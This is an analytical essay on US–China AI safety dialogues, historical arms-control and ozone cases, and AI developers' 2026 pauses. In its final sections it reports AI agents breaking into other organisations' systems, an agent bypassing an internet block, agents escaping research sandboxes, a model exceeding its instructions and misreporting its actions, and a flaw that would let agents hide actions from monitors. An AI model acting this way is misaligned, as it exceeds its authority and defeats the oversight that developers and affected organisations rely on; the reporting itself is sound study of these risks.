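Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have tried something similar for AI. In October of that year, the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, together with Stuart Russell and the former Baidu president Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park in England. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the joint statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four more dialogues have followed.

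| Dialogue | Main proposals | How governments could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Shut down every copy of a system that crosses a red line | Registration of powerful models, monitoring of large data centres, outside audits |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific red lines | Registration of training runs, international audits of national rules |
| Venice, September 2024 | A detailed safety case before the deployment of any model above a set capability level | Audits, software records, mechanisms built into chips |
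| Shanghai, July 2025 | Protection against AI systems that deceive their developers | Testing and monitoring, and an international body to coordinate standards |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyber and biological attacks that use AI | Stronger evaluation of models |

At Ditchley the scientists called for red lines but did not say what they should be. They supplied five in Beijing, set out in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

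- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions to unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

These rules leave a lot open to interpretation. A company could let AI do most of the research on its successor, as long as a person approved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but no international body exists to decide whether the harm was serious enough to cross the fourth line. The scientists did propose that countries whose rules failed an international audit lose access to global markets, which would give even a country that cared only about its own position a reason to comply.

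In Venice the scientists addressed the race more directly. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked governments to treat safety as an area for cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They also asked governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification methods that protect secrets. These methods would first confirm companies' test results and might later let one country check another's claims about its training runs.

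At the Shanghai meeting, the scientists warned that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' controls, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. An inspector who tests such a system may get a misleading result even if the company is honest.

In London the scientists concentrated on attacks by people outside government. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises their warning that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. Preventing such attacks is the kind of common interest that James Fearon identified, and it is easier for rivals to agree on because neither has to accept that its own system is the danger. It also requires less of them, since a government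 can protect its power grid and put better safeguards on its models while still racing to build stronger ones.

The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025) reports that more than 100 experts from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. Their Singapore Consensus covers how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control them after deployment, but it proposes no limits on AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the list, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a research academy under China's industry ministry. Companies can share such research without giving up their place in the race, which probably explains why people from rival companies and countries could support it.

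### Whether the proposals reached governments

Chinese leaders now use language close to that of the dialogues. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, which the scientists had discussed in Venice. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by Jiemian, covers human control of AI and the protection of critical infrastructure, a priority of the London meeting three months earlier.

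The order of events makes it hard to give the dialogues credit. In July 2023, three months before the Ditchley meeting, China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", a statement included in an earlier edition of MIRI's collection. By the time the Ditchley statement appeared, China already required companies to file details of public chatbots with regulators, and Biden had signed his order on reporting large training runs the day before. Both governments had adopted some form of registration before the scientists publicly recommended it, though Trump later abandoned the American version.

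The phrase "red lines" has a similar history. Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, urged agreement on red lines for risks that might be "intolerable to the international community" in a speech at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, according to the consultancy. At the same summit, 16 companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. One was China's Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier. But Anthropic had published its own thresholds in September 2023, so the companies could have got the idea from a competitor.

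The most direct sign of the Ditchley and Beijing statements' influence is that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, cites them in the notes to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The citation shows that officials read the statements, but it commits no government to anything. This is weaker evidence of influence than in the case of the black boxes, where a Soviet leader offered the scientists' proposal to his rival.

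### What is different about AI

The dialogues have good access to officials in China. Their signatories include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai of the industry ministry's research academy. After the Beijing meeting the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton also met Chinese officials privately in July 2025. At that month's conference in Shanghai, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, warned that self-improving AI could escape control. Like Sakharov in 1967, he shows that a rival's own experts may reach the same conclusion without the help of a particular series of meetings.

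Access in Washington is worse. The American signatories who have served in government, such as Ed Felten and Dan Baer, mostly did so under Obama. In the early 1960s, by contrast, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had attended Pugwash. An idea that reaches Xi through the dialogues can help end a race only if someone can also explain it to the American president, or convince him that Chinese leaders are sincere about it.

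Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A seismometer can detect an underground nuclear test without revealing much about the bomb's design. To find out whether an AI model can help build a weapon, inspectors have to test the model itself, and its developer may not want to give them access. Unlike a warhead, a deceptive AI system might also behave differently when inspectors are watching. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong looks for independent checks that would not expose model weights or trade secrets, but cautions that the history of arms control offers only limited guidance.

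The dialogues have proposed such methods but have not yet held a joint demonstration like the physicists' at Semipalatinsk. A comparable experiment might let Chinese researchers confirm how much computing power an American company used to train an old model, and let American researchers do the same for a Chinese model, without either side seeing the other's model weights. This would not reveal secret projects, but it would show governments whether the method worked before they had to rely on it.

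Companies could make such an experiment easier to arrange. In 1986 private scientists could install instruments, but only governments could stop the tests. AI companies own the systems the red lines cover, so they could follow the rules or invite inspectors without waiting for a treaty. Some of their people have signed the scientists' statements, including Zhipu's chief executive, ByteDance's head of research and a researcher at Anthropic. Nobody from OpenAI, Google or Meta is listed as signing the first four statements, and a signature does not bind the signatory's employer. In both Ditchley and Beijing, the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. A company that did so alone would have less to spend on staying ahead, and one that let inspectors in would risk revealing its methods to competitors at home as well as in China.

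## Whether rival governments have acted differently after adopting a shared goal

Rival governments have often announced a shared goal, and some later treated each other quite differently. To judge whether the goal contributed to the change, a reader needs to know whether it came first, what else was different by then, and how long the new conduct lasted. The order matters because a government may announce a shared goal only after it has decided to act differently for other reasons.

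### The plan to share control of atomic energy

The United Nations General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted for it, so they agreed on an absolute goal more than three years before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

The American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal. Their report of March 1946 argued that inspectors could not enforce a ban by themselves. Countries would use similar plants for electricity and for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each plant was for. Acheson and Lilienthal wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in a government's hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The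 authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government would not gain much of a lead by seizing the ones on its territory.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June. His version added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban the weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out controls.

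Each plan required one side to be vulnerable first. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while only the United States had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building any. The commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none at the end of December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

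Neither government changed its conduct. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the negotiators were still meeting, and its stockpile grew from about nine bombs in mid-1946 to about 50 two years later. The Soviet Union continued its programme and tested a bomb in August 1949. Both governments may have sincerely preferred a world without atomic weapons, but they could not agree on a safe way to achieve one.

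### An offer to go to the Moon together

The Moon race was less dangerous, and its main cost was money. In September 1963 Kennedy asked the UN General Assembly why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", and suggested a joint expedition. In November he told NASA to work out proposals, but he died ten days later. Congress then required NASA to get its consent before spending money on a joint landing. The Soviet government never formally accepted the offer, and in August 1964 it approved its own landing programme. American astronauts landed alone in July 1969.

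Kennedy's interests had shifted before he made the offer. In November 1962 he told NASA's administrator that he was not that interested in space, and that the expense made sense only as a way to beat the Soviet Union. By the following autumn, Congress was cutting NASA's budget and relations with Moscow had improved, so sharing the cost looked more attractive.

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed in May 1972 to fly a joint mission. An Apollo and a Soyuz spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for about two days. The mission cost the United States about $250 million, or 1% of what it had spent on Apollo. By the time of the flight, the Americans had won the race to the Moon and the Soviet Union had suspended work on its Moon rocket, so neither had to give up a lead. American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

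### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

The United States and the Soviet Union made much larger changes in the late 1980s. In 1982 an international commission led by Olof Palme popularised the term "common security", the idea that neither side in a nuclear rivalry could make itself safe at the other's expense. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in November 1985, they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and that they would not "seek to achieve military superiority". This is about as close as two rivals have come to renouncing the relative criterion in writing.

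In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a team outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. These missiles carried only a small part of the two countries' warheads, which totalled more than 60,000 in 1986.

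The shared goal came two years before the treaty, but the treaty's main idea was older than both. In November 1981 Reagan had proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles, and Soviet leaders refused. In late 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. The Soviet intermediate-range missiles threatened Europe and Asia but not most of the United States. Soviet leaders could therefore give up more than two missiles for each American one and still improve their relative position.

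Saying that a nuclear war could not be won had also done little by itself. Reagan had been saying so since April 1982, while he was rapidly enlarging American forces.

Gorbachev is better evidence that a leader's goal can matter. His predecessors, Andropov and Chernenko, also led a country with a weak economy and an enormous military budget, and neither made comparable concessions. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops, without a treaty and whether or not the West did the same. But the price of oil, a main Soviet export, had roughly halved in 1986, so he was also under more financial pressure than they were. It is hard to say how much he would have conceded with more money or without his ideas about mutual security.

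The INF Treaty lasted until August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence from Geneva. Their statement came with no new inspections and no change in the five governments' aims. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and its leaders hinted that they might use nuclear weapons if the West interfered. The Pentagon estimated that China's stockpile grew from about 400 warheads in 2022 to more than 600 by mid-2024.

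### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention is a clear example of rivals adopting a shared goal with no way to check each other's compliance. Governments that signed it in April 1972 promised, "for the sake of all mankind", never to develop or stockpile biological weapons. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

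Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and American officials destroyed the stockpile over the next few years. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and that poorer countries might learn from a successful American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States therefore had both a humanitarian reason to give up the weapons and an interest in keeping its military advantage over other countries.

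The Soviet Union did the opposite. Around 1973 its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared civilian but developed biological weapons. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

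Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Satellites could not show whether they were, because a factory can grow bacteria for weapons in the same kind of tanks it uses for vaccines. An official who believed that the other side had a secret programme had no way to find out that he was wrong, so the treaty could not provide the reassurance that restraint in a trust dilemma requires.

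### How substitutes changed the cost of protecting the ozone layer

Countries that signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 changed their conduct more, and for longer, than those in any of the military cases. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and scientists had warned since 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The protocol originally required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1998. In 1990 governments agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. World production fell from more than a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010.

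Governments shared the goal of protecting the ozone layer before they limited CFCs, but strong new evidence also came before the limits. In March 1985, governments declared that they wanted to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on CFCs. That May, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Cutting CFCs also made economic sense for the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that complying would cost the country about $21 billion. The benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries complied and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. By those figures, cutting CFCs was the American government's best choice whatever other countries did, so it was in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust dilemma.

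Substitutes made the choice easier for companies. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also had reason to want international limits, since purely American ones would have helped its foreign rivals. The protocol helped bring about cheaper substitutes, which then let governments set stricter targets.

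Poorer countries had less to gain at first. In 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Compliance is fairly easy to check because the gases mix into the air everywhere. Scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019.

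### The Bletchley Declaration and the Biden–Xi understanding

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that frontier AI (the most capable models) could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It was the first statement on frontier AI safety that both the United States and China signed. Governments changed some of what they did. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test models, and the countries at the summit supported an international scientific report on AI's risks. But Britain had set up a taskforce for such work earlier that year, and the declaration set no limits and did not require anyone to slow down.

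The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China two weeks before both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. Their rivalry continued after the summit. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration and the United States refused.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on the narrower goal of keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials had already stated this policy in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. There is no public sign that either government had planned to hand the decision to a machine, and neither offered a way to verify compliance. The promise was easy to make because few leaders want to give up their power to decide on nuclear war. Sixteen days later, the United States tightened its chip controls again.

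### The dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. The arguments for holding them were partly competitive. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States.

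During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They described the agreement in almost the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue".

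The incident channel addresses a real danger, since an AI agent that accidentally breaks into a foreign hospital's computers could look like part of an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on.

A made-up example shows why it matters that companies report accidents to their own government. Suppose a government thinks that 20% of serious intrusions from its rival's country are deliberate and the rest are accidents. The rival promptly reports 80% of the accidents, and falsely reports 10% of the deliberate attacks as accidents. A report then lowers the estimated chance that an intrusion was deliberate from 20% to 3%, but silence raises it to 53%. A government that stays silent because its companies have told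 it nothing may therefore look guiltier than it would have without the reporting channel.

A direct line between rival governments can work as intended without slowing an arms race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they exchanged messages. By 1986, the Soviet nuclear stockpile had grown from about 4,000 warheads to about 40,000.

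### What the November round produced

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, set fairly modest aims before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of decisions, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

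The main reported result of their meeting on 19 November was an agreement, described by Bessent the next day, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its standing is less clear. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included it. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

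TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored. Wars would be fought very differently depending on whether a commander had to confirm every strike or could approve an operation once and let the software choose the targets.

A separate session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place, and neither government appears to have announced any results by early December. The military talks have been more regular, with meetings in Washington and Shanghai in November. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about the memorandum.

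There is no public evidence that the dialogue has led either country to delay a model, limit a training run or withdraw a weapon. Five days after the September summit, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The command could still keep humans in charge of major decisions, but the plan suggests little restraint. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* reported that on 1 December China's commerce ministry included that rule in a list of American measures that it said violated the presidents' consensus.

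American officials never offered to make avoiding catastrophe, rather than winning, their measure of success. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead. Trump announced some "joint guardrails" and then repeated that whoever won would win. Neither government has made avoiding catastrophe its main goal, so the dialogue can't show whether two governments that did would slow a race.

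The US-China talks on AI safety may depend on the American lead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump is more willing to allow the talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If he is right, the talks could become harder to continue once China catches up. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

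### What made shared goals work

| Case | Change in conduct | Did the shared goal come first? | What else had changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | None | Yes | Little | No agreement |
| Joint Moon mission, 1963 | None | No agreement | Budgets and relations with Moscow | Offer lapsed |
| Apollo–Soyuz, 1975 | One joint flight | No, the race had ended | The Moon race was over | Next docking in 1995 |
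| Geneva statement and INF Treaty, 1985–87 | 2,692 missiles destroyed | Yes, but the American proposal was older | New American missiles, a new Soviet leader, falling oil income | Until 2019 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States disarmed and the Soviet Union expanded | Not for the United States | American officials saw little military value in the weapons | American programme stayed closed |
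| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | CFC production almost ended | Yes | Ozone hole, then cheaper substitutes | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | More testing, no slowdown | Partly | More capable AI models | Partly |
| Biden–Xi understanding, 2024 | None visible | Not for the United States | Little | Restated more broadly in 2026 |
| US–China AI dialogue, 2026 | Talks, but no known change to development or deployment | Yes, for the talks | Break-ins by AI agents | Too early to tell |

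None of these cases shows that a shared goal alone changed how two rivals behaved. Verification wasn't enough either, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their missiles only after both had other reasons to give the missiles up. The two large successes, over missiles and CFCs, combined a shared goal with a change in interests and a way to detect cheating. But these are a few famous cases, so they can't show how often the same combination fails. The shared goal may still have helped by making leaders look for a deal once their interests allowed one.

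AI is hard to inspect, more like biological weapons than missiles. It may resemble CFCs in that some safety work benefits a country even if its rival does none, as in Matt Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel". By the 1988 estimate, the United States could get more than a third of the Montreal Protocol's benefits by acting alone, at very little cost. An American or Chinese official who expects safety work to make their country lose its lead would find acting alone much less attractive.

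## Whether AI developers slow down when it may cost them their lead

Companies face the same choice between safety work and keeping their lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a rival's conduct would affect their own, and both paused some of their work in 2026. Those pauses are the closest thing to a test of whether a developer will let rivals gain on it, although each company had more than one reason to pause.

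### Three written rules about rivals

OpenAI made the most generous promise, in its 2018 Charter. It feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

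Keeping that promise would mean giving up the lead for the sake of the outcome, as the absolute criterion requires. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and developers seldom see their rivals that way. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society.

The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out its promise to step aside for a careful leader, according to Euronews (2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI had a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. If no single developer is meant to win, OpenAI would have no leader to step aside for.

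OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which it revised in 2025, allows the company to weaken its safeguards in response to a rival. The framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical and requires safeguards for each level. If a rival develops or releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

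OpenAI's reasoning resembles Polborn's model, in which careful players loosen their restrictions to match the least careful one. OpenAI's last condition lets it come close to the rival's level of safeguards without matching it. But if the rival then weakened its safeguards further, OpenAI could lower its own again.

Anthropic tied its conduct more directly to that of its competitors. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, it committed to delay only in certain situations.

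| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
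| A competitor is close and its safety measures are weak or unknown | None to delay |

The last row covers the case that the other three leave out, which may be the most common one in a close race. Even in the first row, Anthropic promises to wait only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic considered a lead of under two months insignificant, then in the earlier example of a six-month lead and a nine-month safety task, its promise would lapse after four months, with five months of safety work left.

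Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also said that its old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new wording has a similar weakness, because a company that doesn't want to wait has an incentive to believe that its lead is small.

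People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Someone who had pushed for the change defended it in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They pointed out that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post thought the old policy was clearly unconditional and called the change "massive". In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it could still pause when the policy did not require it to.

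### What the companies stopped in 2026

The main stoppages began after AI agents at both companies gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Several of these stoppages affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The July break-in and signs of critical hacking ability in a new model, Astra | Some research under new controls |
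| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Security and alignment | Lower-risk training |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | An agent in training had reached the internet | Apparently, service to customers |
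| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Deception and exceeding its authority in tests | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI had already paused internal access to another model, which it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, that the model had failed in new ways that its tests had not caught.

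The August delay followed partly from a rule OpenAI had written in advance. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development as well as before release. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release. There is no sign that it tried to use its clause about rivals to avoid the delay.

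OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety research to the secure systems first. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. It judged its safeguards good enough to begin releasing Astra that week, but limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

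The September pause began after an agent in training bypassed a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could show it was false. If this alert was top priority, staff missed that target by about two hours.

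Before resuming model training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Some escaped and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from the one that had reached the internet, because in tests it sometimes went beyond its instructions without asking and did not accurately report what it had done. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint reports that Astra was less likely to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

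Anthropic was at first more confident in public than OpenAI. On 14 August it said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed stoppages of its own. They were narrower than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which is longer than either of OpenAI's two training pauses. In mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a model, Muse, over safety and security concerns.

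### The employees' letter and the executives' promises

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios noted that by August all the leading developers had settled on "pacing" as a milder word for what they were doing, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Amodei's September essay had almost the same phrase as its title, and called for slower development while keeping the democracies' lead. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI, but did not commit xAI to anything in that post. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together.

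Anthropic began to keep its promise within five weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR is to publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that they had not been given the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as keeping its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, which is easier to provide than employee-level access.

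These promises reduce a company's lead only slightly, because evaluators can watch a model's training without slowing it. Amodei's second step, an agreement among developers to limit the rate of progress, would reduce that lead much more, and developers don't seem to have reached one by early December. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators could still make such an agreement easier to reach.

### Why the companies paused

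Security failures best explain when OpenAI paused training. Both pauses began after its agents escaped their limits, and training resumed after the company strengthened its defences. A company that cared only about staying ahead would also want to keep agents from roaming its network, where they could damage its research or expose its secrets. But in August OpenAI did somewhat more than repair its defences, holding back its largest run partly to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

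OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but he also thought more of its researchers would leave if it didn't pause. A developer that loses its researchers may lose its lead. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any harm to them could lead to lawsuits.

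The shelved release is better evidence of concern for safety, because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell within weeks. But customers also want a model that stays within its instructions and reports truthfully on its work. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a recent model to sell.

The pauses may also have been too short to threaten anyone's position. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If it had made no progress in that time, a rival two months behind would have closed about 40% of the gap. OpenAI probably lost less ground than that, because some work continued and Anthropic had stopped some of its own work.

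OpenAI's new monitoring may set the company back more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If it applied to all of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would use a sixth of the total, or about two months' worth a year. The true share is surely lower, but unlike a pause, monitoring will use computing power for as long as the company continues it.

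OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold for another two weeks after its closest competitor said it did not need to pause. This is some evidence that a company will sometimes hold back alone. But neither company has yet faced the hardest case, in which the safety work would take longer than its lead.

The length of a pause may be the wrong measure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking as long as necessary to meet a reasonable safety standard. Outsiders can't yet confirm that OpenAI has met such a standard. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness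 that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

### Whether competitors moved ahead

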